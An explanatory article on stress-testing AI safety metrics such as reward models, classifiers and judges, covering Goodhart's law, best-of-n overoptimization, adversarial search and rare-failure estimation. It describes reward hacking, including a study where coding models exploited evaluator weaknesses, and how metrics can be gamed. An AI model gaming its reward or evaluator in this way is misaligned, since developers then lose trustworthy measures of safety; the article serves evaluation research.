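# Adversarial search and sampling as stress tests of AI safety metrics

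## Safety metrics, gold measurements and exploits

A safety metric is an automatic score that AI developers use in place of a costly measurement of whether an output, or a whole system, is safe or good. The score may come from a reward model, a classifier or a judge. Developers train models against these scores, filter outputs with them and consult them before a release, so it matters whether a score stays accurate when outputs are optimized or selected to raise it. A stress test raises the score on purpose to check this. In a mild test, the tester samples many outputs, keeps the highest-scoring ones and checks whether they are good. In a harsher test, called adversarial search, the tester looks for outputs that score well but are bad.

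### Why a score stands in for a judgment

A gold measurement is the measurement that a metric approximates. It is usually careful human review, which is slow. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Their published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons, and the training set alone took thousands of hours of labelers' time. A training run needs a score for every output the model produces during training, and no team of reviewers could supply that many.

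Researchers who study metrics have the same problem, because they need many gold scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained other reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then get a gold score for any output immediately. However, the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, as the paper acknowledges.

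A reward model is a language model with an extra part that outputs a single number, or score. It is trained on pairs of responses to give the one people preferred a higher score. The difference between two scores translates into a predicted probability that people would prefer the higher-scoring response. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Because only differences between scores are meaningful, a pass mark has to be set relative to a reference point. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

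A classifier sorts outputs into categories. A safety classifier might estimate the probability that a reply contains instructions for building a weapon, and the developer picks a cutoff above which the system blocks the reply. It is trained on single examples labeled, for instance, "harmful" or "harmless", whereas a reward model is trained on comparisons between outputs.

A judge is a language model that receives written instructions and something to grade. The instructions fix the form of the score. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one judge can answer only yes or no when asked whether a summary is good. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), GPT-4 compares two summaries and returns A, B or a tie. Prompt writers also add instructions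 to address faults, but only those they have noticed. For example, the yes-or-no prompt includes an instruction that a summary that replies to the post is bad, and the A-or-B prompt includes one to ignore the order of the summaries.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe all such scores as compressions. A human objective has many parts but the score is a single number or verdict, so outputs of very different quality can score the same, as when a valid proof ties with a fabricated argument. They treat reward hacking, in which a model raises its score while failing the task, as the inevitable result of optimizing against a compressed score. This claim is too strong because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a single number can rank outputs correctly for a given task. Reward hacking requires both an error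 in the score and an optimizer able to exploit it, and testing is needed to find out whether a particular metric has such errors.

### The exploit set

Fix a prompt, and let p be the base policy, the model whose outputs a tester samples before any optimization against the metric. The base policy gives every possible output y a probability p(y). Write M(y) for the metric's score and G(y) for the gold measurement. With a pass mark m for the metric and a floor g for the gold measurement, the exploit set is

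E = { y : M(y) ≥ m and G(y) < g }.

An exploit is an output that the metric M scores as good and the gold measurement scores as bad. A good output with a low score is also a mistake, and it wastes good work, but it is not an exploit because optimizing for M does not favor low-scoring outputs.

Suppose an office grades summaries with a program that gives one point per ten words, up to ten points, with a pass mark of 7. A careful reader also marks each summary out of ten, and anything under 4 is unacceptable. The text to be summarized is a post by a young man who wants tips for a first date at the beach. An eighty-word summary that repeats four times how nervous he is and never mentions the beach gets 8 from the program and 2 from the reader, so it belongs to E. An eleven-word summary that includes the date, the beach and his question gets 1 from the program and 9 from the reader. The program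 fails this summary unfairly, but the summary is not an exploit.

Learned metrics have the same weakness in a milder form. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a correlation of 0.72 between length and score in a reward model for long answers to questions. They then trained a language model on a target length alone instead of the reward model's score. Its answers beat those of the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a model trained on the score. The graders were language models that may also have favored length, so the similar results could reflect a flaw in the graders as well as in the reward model.

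### Gradients, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Language models, reward models and most classifiers are long formulas with adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a language model has millions or billions. A gradient lists, for each number that goes into the formula, how much the result would change if that number grew slightly. A training program computes the gradient for the parameters, moves each one a small step in the direction that improves the result, and repeats this many times. Someone with access to a metric's internals can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient for the input, to find which changes to the input would raise the metric's score fastest.

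In reinforcement learning, the model (called a policy) produces an output, the metric returns a score, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model has no correct answer to copy, and the procedure requires only the scores, not access to the metric's internals. When the scores come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

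KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far an optimized policy π has moved from the base policy p. For each output that π produces, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that output is under π than under p, then average over π's outputs:

KL(π ‖ p) = average, over y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / p(y)].

Two identical policies have a KL of zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Best-of-n selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n. This grows very slowly with n, reaching only about 10 nats at the n = 60,000 that Gao and colleagues tested. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did, partly to keep the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training. However, KL is a poor way to compare methods. Gao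 and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL far more than best-of-n selection does for a similar gain, and they note that a small, well-aimed shift can change a model's behavior a great deal.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone leans on it "for control purposes". The version that most people know, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is one that *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits to Strathern in 1997. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four forms:

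- Regressional: selecting for a high M also selects for errors in M's favor, so G comes out lower than M suggested.
- Extremal: selection reaches outputs unlike those on which anyone observed the link between M and G, and the link fails there.
- Causal: an intervention raises M, or something that M depends on, in a way that breaks its link with G.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, acts on its knowledge of the metric.

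Answer length can fail as a measure of quality in several of these ways. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on answers that improved with length, but only up to a point. Past that point the pattern stops, and the failure is extremal. If informative answers merely happen to be longer, padding adds length without information, and the failure is causal. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* retells an adversarial case from colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid a bounty for rat tails and the catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

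The forms differ in how much harm extra optimization does. Suppose M is G plus an independent error, and G and the error are both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that expected G rises with M at a fixed rate, which is the variance of G divided by the sum of the variances of G and the error. If the variances are equal, each extra point of M raises expected G by half a point. A metric that failed only in this regressional way would overstate the gains from optimization, but the gains would be real however strong the optimization.

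Errors with heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution, can reverse this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same sum of goal and error and shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "strong" only for cases where the average G among outputs scoring above a threshold falls toward its minimum as the threshold rises. This is hard to test for because the far tail of the error determines whether the outcome is harmless or disastrous, and an ordinary sample contains very little of that tail.

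Adversarial failures are even harder to predict by extrapolation. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the trends they had measured might break once models could. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for this ability by scoring, on a scale of 0 to 5, the written reasoning of models doing coding tasks. One criterion is whether a model identifies a usable way to exploit the gap between the proxy and the gold standard. In that coding environment, models visibly hacked only once they also showed, when questioned directly, a measurable understanding of the evaluator and its weak points.

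### Two questions for a stress test

A tester may want to know how often ordinary outputs are exploits, or whether an optimizer can find exploits at all. The frequency is p(E), the total probability that the base policy gives to the exploit set E, and random sampling can estimate it unless it is very small. Whether an optimizer can find exploits depends on whether E contains anything within reach of its search budget, which covers metric queries, compute, time and access to the metric's internals. A search with gradients may easily find an output that the base policy would practically never produce, even though that output adds almost nothing to p(E).

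A metric that is rarely wrong on ordinary samples can still fail under search. Suppose one ordinary output in a million is an exploit. A tester who reads a thousand samples has about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. But a policy that produced only exploits, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, would have a KL divergence of only log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, from the base policy. One policy that Stiennon and colleagues optimized hard against an early reward model had a KL of 250, so distance from the base policy gives little protection. The metric is protected if good outputs score higher than every exploit, because an optimizer that chases the score will then favor good outputs over exploits. Otherwise, a one-in-a-million error can become the usual output.

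A metric's accuracy depends on the source of the outputs it scores, and optimization changes that source. In the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the larger reward model did well on ordinary material. It preferred labelers' improved versions of summaries 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% of human evaluators, and it preferred original summaries to versions with people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. Under heavy optimization, however, an earlier version of the model became anti-correlated with human preference. A metric can also lose accuracy without anyone optimizing against it. ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models that had only imitated human examples, but about 50% of the time, which is chance level, on summaries from the better model trained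 with human feedback.

Tests with weak optimizers remain attractive because they take little compute and require only samples and scores. If a metric's errors grow smoothly with optimization, testers can extrapolate from a weak test. But a weak test may show no breakdown if the errors begin abruptly in a region that only a strong optimizer reaches. *Embedded Agency* (2019) associates this danger with the extremal form of Goodhart's law. When a weak test finds no breakdown, testers therefore still need to know whether it predicts what a strong optimizer will find.

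## Best-of-n selection and ordinary training as stress tests

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to stress-test a metric. Developers also use it to pick a reply or to collect good replies for further training, so the test reflects actual practice. For each prompt, the tester draws n outputs independently from the base policy p, keeps the one that the metric scores highest and takes a gold measurement of it. The average of these measurements over many prompts is the gold score of best-of-n at that n. The tester then repeats this for larger n and looks for overoptimization, where the metric score still rises while the gold score falls.

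A tester can draw the whole curve from one large sample. Suppose the tester has N outputs for a prompt, ranked from the lowest metric score to the highest. In a random pick of n outputs, the one at rank i is the highest only if the pick includes it and the other n − 1 come from the i − 1 outputs below it. The probability of this is C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting each output's gold score by this probability and adding the results gives a much less noisy estimate than a single pick would. Gao and colleagues used this method, which requires gold scores for nearly all N outputs. If human reviewers assign the gold scores, the plain procedure requires less reading, because they read only one output per prompt for each n.

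### The factor-n limit

Best-of-n can select an output y only if y is among the n draws. Each draw from the base policy is y with probability p(y), so the chance that y appears is at most n × p(y). Best-of-n therefore makes no output more than n times as likely as under the base policy, and the same bound holds for any set of outputs, including the exploit set E.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-n returns a given output y when no two outputs tie. Let a be the probability that a base output scores at or below y, and b the probability that it scores strictly below y. Best-of-n returns y when all n draws score at or below y but not all of them score below it, which has probability aⁿ − bⁿ. This expression equals (a − b) multiplied by a sum of n terms, none larger than 1. Since a − b is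 p(y), the probability is again at most n × p(y).

If one base output in a million is an exploit, as in the earlier case, 1,000 samples have about a 0.1% chance of containing one. The chance rises to about 6% with 60,000 samples, and reaching 50% takes about 693,000. Even when the sample contains an exploit, best-of-n returns it only if nothing else in the sample scores higher. Using more prompts helps. If every prompt has the same exploit rate, drawing 1,000 samples for each of 1,000 prompts gives a 63% chance of finding at least one exploit. Testers can also use a separate technique to estimate how often such rare failures occur from the pattern of the scores they did sample.

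Some systems sample until an output reaches a pass mark, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. The accepted outputs follow the base policy's distribution restricted to outputs that pass, so the share of exploits among them is the base probability of an exploit, p(E), divided by the probability of passing. If one base output in a thousand passes and one in a million is an exploit, then one accepted output in a thousand is an exploit, and the system draws a thousand outputs on average for each one it accepts. Raising the pass mark makes exploits more common among accepted outputs if it removes a larger share of the good outputs than of the exploits.

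### The KL formula and where it fails

The formula already given for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation if ties are impossible and no single output has much probability. Let u be the fraction of base outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw from the base policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n × uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of outputs at that rank. KL is the average logarithm of the factor, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, so

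KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and about 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beyond small n, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a base policy that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a metric that scores 1 higher. As n grows, best-of-n outputs 1 almost every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain repeats, which is usually true of long replies. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", it is already much too high at n of about 20.

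In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The true KL levels off early and stays flat until n approaches 10,000, when the rare output begins to appear and be selected. A tester who stopped while the KL was flat would wrongly conclude that further sampling made no difference.

### How the gold score rises and falls

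The experiments Gao and colleagues published in 2022 used GPT-3-generation models, which are small and old by current standards, but later work still starts from the researchers' formulas. The base policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. The metrics under test, called proxies, were reward models trained on the gold model's labels, which marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs to check the proxies. They also shifted the scores so that the base policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

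They then optimized against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fitted the average gold score:

- best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain and β sets the later loss, and both vary by method and proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

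Take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration for best-of-n. These are round numbers, not values from the experiment.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which corresponds to an n of about 1,400, so a tester who stopped at n = 100 would see only improvement. After the peak, the score declines slowly. At n = 60,000 it is only 0.09 below its maximum, a drop so small that a tester needs many prompts to tell it from noise. It would not return to the base policy's level until n reached about 200 billion.

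The test at n = 100 still gives some information about the peak. The gold score rises by 0.27 between 10 and 100 samples, but by only 0.07 between 100 and 1,000. A tester can estimate where the peak lies by fitting the formula to the bend in the early part of the curve, much as Gao and colleagues extrapolated from 1,000 samples to 60,000. The estimate would miss a cluster of exploits with a probability of one in a million, because such a cluster would almost certainly not appear in the first hundred samples.

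Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both. Only two policy sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that the result of testing a metric with a small policy applies to a large one.

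The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can differ greatly from them. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55, so the gold model scored this wrong answer above the correct one, "A sponge".

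### Ordinary training as a test

A tester can also run ordinary training on the metric, save copies of the policy during training and take gold measurements of each copy's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. The updates reinforce any high-scoring exploit the policy happens to find, although this training isn't aimed at finding exploits, as the training of a dedicated attacker model is.

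Training has no factor-n limit because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. If every update doubled the probability of some kind of output, twenty updates would make it about a million times as likely. However, training can reinforce only outputs that the policy generates. A run that generates 100,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of never producing a one-in-a-million exploit, unless earlier updates have made similar outputs more common. Training therefore reaches an exploit most easily through small steps that each raise the score, as when slightly padded answers score slightly higher, whereas best-of-n needs one of its n samples to contain the full exploit.

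The KL penalty makes this test milder. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the set-up with open models and deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human labelers. For a single reward model, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to remove overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably. A metric that holds up in training under a strong penalty may fail under a weaker one.

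Coste and colleagues also tested groups of five reward models, scoring each output by the lowest of the five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. They saw no overoptimization of these combined metrics with best-of-n up to n = 12,500. PPO without a KL penalty still overoptimized them somewhat, which suggests that best-of-n results don't always carry over to training.

### Why KL cannot rank different optimizers

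KL can be used to compare amounts of optimization within a single method, where gold scores follow a regular curve in KL, but a higher KL does not make one method a stronger test than another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain and for a similar loss. Even with α = 1 and β = 0.2 in both formulas, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d = e⁴, or about 55, which is a KL of roughly 3,000 nats, against 6.25 nats for best-of-n. The real constants differ between the methods, so this comparison shows only how much more slowly log d grows than d.

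Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, small changes accumulate over updates, and KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. Many of these changes are unrelated to quality. Suppose a policy began every reply with a greeting that the base policy uses once in a million replies, and otherwise continued as the base policy would after that greeting. The policy would have done no useful search, but its KL would be 13.8 nats, more than that of best-of-n at n = 60,000.

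In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the largest best-of-n test, at n = 12,500, had a KL of about 8.4 nats, while the PPO runs mostly stayed below 150. By the formula, best-of-n would need more than 10⁶⁵ samples to reach a KL of 150. This gap doesn't mean that PPO was that much stronger as a search. Coste and colleagues attribute the difference in scale to both the algorithms and the way they calculated KL.

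*Direct alignment* methods train a policy from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d), also fits the results of this training, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measurement. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, did about as well. The data may not show which formula is right over the range that experiments cover, and the two give very different forecasts beyond that range.

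### Metric score, queries and compute

The metric score that an optimizer reaches is a better basis for comparison than KL divergence, because it is the quantity being optimized. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. However, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold, and later peaked at a higher gold score. The metric score also works for a search that produces a single output, such as a gradient attack, where a divergence between policies means little.

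Reward models score in different units, so a score of 2 from one does not mean the same as a score of 2 from another. Win rates avoid this problem but soon stop distinguishing strong tests from stronger ones. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a fresh base output, by the metric's own scores, at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is already 99% at n = 100. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, so testers also cannot easily forecast the score that a larger search will reach.

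Counting queries to the metric makes sense when access to it is limited. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures effort this way, by the number of outputs that a method samples and scores. However, methods that use the same number of queries can differ greatly in how effectively they search. Best-of-n uses n queries for every prompt and starts again with the next prompt, and its thousandth draw is no more likely to score well than its first. Training uses earlier scores to change what the policy generates later, and the trained policy can be applied to new prompts without further queries.

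Compute covers generation and training as well as scoring, so it applies to any optimizer. Best-of-n soon needs a lot of it. Coste and colleagues used about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them with the proxy and gold models. At the same rate, n = 60,000 would take nearly 3,400 hours and add only 1.6 nats. But compute also depends on model size, hardware and code quality, and an inefficient search can use a lot. A comparison of different optimizers is most informative when it plots gold score against metric score and reports queries and compute alongside.

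### Where best-of-n starts to do harm

The turning point varies widely in n across recent measurements. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites the lowest value, n = 16, from an older result by Dubois and colleagues (2023). With a quarter of the preference labels wrong, best-of-n got worse beyond that point, which is less than 2 nats from the base policy.

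Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided the problem of a flawed gold model by using questions with known answers. They sampled up to 512 answers to each question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On the harder MATH-500 it went from 11.5% to 8.5%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, from 17.3% to 1.7%. All three tests used the same reward model and base policy, so finding that an n is safe for one kind of prompt is little evidence that it is safe for another.

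Yu and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer that looked unlike the base model's usual answers. The penalty reduced the drop on GSM8K from almost 8 points to 1.5, which supports the view that unusual outputs with inflated scores cause most of the damage.

The factor-n limit helps explain why a good average can hide such a failure. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so the metric's mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most n times its mean squared error on ordinary base outputs. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the mean squared error on base outputs is 0.01, this bound already reaches 1, the largest possible error, at n = 100. The actual error may be much smaller, but a tester cannot determine this from the average error on ordinary outputs alone.

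Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can work well if n suits the problem, but that performance can degrade once n passes a critical threshold. Much depends on *coverage*, which measures how readily the base policy produces good outputs. If the target policy gives only good answers and the base policy gives them 5% of the time, the coverage number is 1/0.05 = 20, where a higher number is worse. They show that no selection method, however much compute it uses, can guarantee a loss smaller than √(coverage × ε²)/4. With a coverage number of 20 and an ε² of 0.01, that is about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst case may be rare in practice, but the result means that a weaker base policy can make the same metric less safe to optimize.

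The amount of training data behind the metric also matters. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts. The highest gold gain in each test grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for plain log M. The square root's advantage was clearer for larger proxies.

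Their explanation treats the quality of each response as a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the metric has no information about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws lies at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, which limits the gain from selection. This limit rises very slowly with M. If the gain were proportional to the square root of log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only 40%. The curve fitted even though the real gold scores in the experiment were not normally distributed.

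Aouad and colleagues obtained similar curves when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives high-scoring samples more weight instead of selecting only the top one. Tilting is an idealized form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But their version only reweighted the same 8,192 responses, so it could not reach outputs that the base policy had not produced. They leave tests with real policy training and with human preferences to later work.

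For best-of-n, their theory suggests that a tester should increase n as the metric improves. The useful KL budget is about the logarithm of M, up to a constant, and the KL of best-of-n is about log n − 1. Because their upper and lower bounds differ, the turning point in n could grow as slowly as the square root of M or as fast as M itself. If a developer retrained a reward model on a hundred times as many comparisons, a tester would need between ten and a hundred times as many samples per prompt to apply comparable pressure.

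## Estimating failures too rare to sample

A test that finds no exploits still puts an upper limit on how common they are. If exploits occur at rate r under the base policy p, then N independent samples all miss them with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this *rule of three*, a tester who finds no exploit in N samples can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/N. The limit is one in a thousand after 3,000 clean samples, but lowering it to one in a million takes three million, each with a gold measurement.

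This limit applies to the base policy and weakens quickly under selection. Best-of-n can return an exploit only if at least one of its n samples is an exploit, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. After 3,000 clean samples, the exploit rate is therefore at most about 10% under best-of-100, 63% under best-of-1,000 and 99% under best-of-5,000. The samples give no limit on the exploit rate of a policy that training has moved away from p.

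### Extrapolating from the highest observed scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to predict the worst result over many more queries. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model answers that query with a specified kind of bad output. Queries that have never produced a bad reply still provide information, because the elicitation probability might be one in a million for one and one in a thousand for another.

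The method converts each elicitation probability h into a score, ψ = −log(−log h), which rises with h. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern, in which the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score above ψ is close to a straight line:

log(fraction above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the fraction to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

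ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

On this line, each tenfold increase in n divides −log h by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is at least 10⁻² for one query in 10,000 and at least 10⁻¹ for one in 100,000.

The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a normal curve fitted to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. However, the researchers' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses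 must have been very large.

With only ten scores, the forecast can change depending on which queries are in the test. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which fails if attackers adapt to the model. Most of the experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this can be calculated from the model's output probabilities without repeated sampling. This shortcut works only for exploits whose wording the tester already knows.

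### Importance sampling

A tester can also sample from a different distribution, q, that produces exploits more often, and then correct for the difference. This is called importance sampling. Each exploit y counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1:

exploit rate under p = average, over y drawn from q, of [p(y)/q(y) if y is an exploit, otherwise 0].

Suppose q makes every exploit 100,000 times as likely, raising their total rate from one in a million to one in ten. A thousand samples from q would contain about 100 exploits, each with a weight of 0.00001. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the thousand samples gives the correct rate of one in a million. But if q almost never produces one kind of exploit, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will reveal this.

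*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the method to harmful replies to a fixed query. The researchers obtain q by activation steering, which makes an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activations. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful reply.

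Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied much rarer events. They call the general problem *low-probability estimation*: estimating how often a model's output has some property, over a precisely defined distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to sample. In their experiments, the rare event was a small language model (one, two or four layers) choosing a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, and then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 model calls.

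Two importance sampling methods did best. Both used gradients to find input tokens that made the target output more likely. One treated each input position separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, which let it find combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to a model's internal activations or output scores and uses it to calculate the probability of the event. The better version splits each of n recorded activations into two parts and recombines the parts as if they were independent, producing n² synthetic activations. This version was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling, and it doesn't require finding an input that causes the event.

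Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it is at least as hard as adversarial search. Wu and Hilton show how a probability can be estimated without finding such an input, using the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from the input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of the code's probability.

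Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested these methods on the same models and inputs. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, while the activation method's estimates were too high. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such zeros with a fitted curve, but fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have.

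Parulekar and Liu's own method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into more common steps. An event with a probability of one in a billion, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten. At each step, the program keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them and randomly changes the copies. The resulting estimates were less biased but varied more in accuracy from token to token. When the researchers penalized underestimates much more than overestimates, as may be appropriate for a safety test, the older activation method did better because it tended to overestimate.

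All these experiments on rare tokens used small models and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton suggest defining more complicated events by a judge's verdict, such as GPT-4 answering that a piece of code contains bugs. For exploits, this would replace the gold measurement with another metric, whose errors would affect the estimate.

### Learning from weaker agents

Choosing a good q is difficult when failures are rare, because there are few examples to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gave an early solution for two simulated agents, a racing car and a humanoid that had to stay standing. The finished humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, but earlier versions had fallen much more often. The researchers used records from training to build a predictor that estimated the risk of failure from the starting conditions.

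To find a failure, their program drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, it sampled risky starting conditions more often and corrected for this with importance weights. The table compares the number of episodes needed with and without the predictor. The rate estimates had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

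| Task | Random testing | With the predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a crash (car, median) | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a fall (humanoid, median) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate (car) | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate (humanoid) | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

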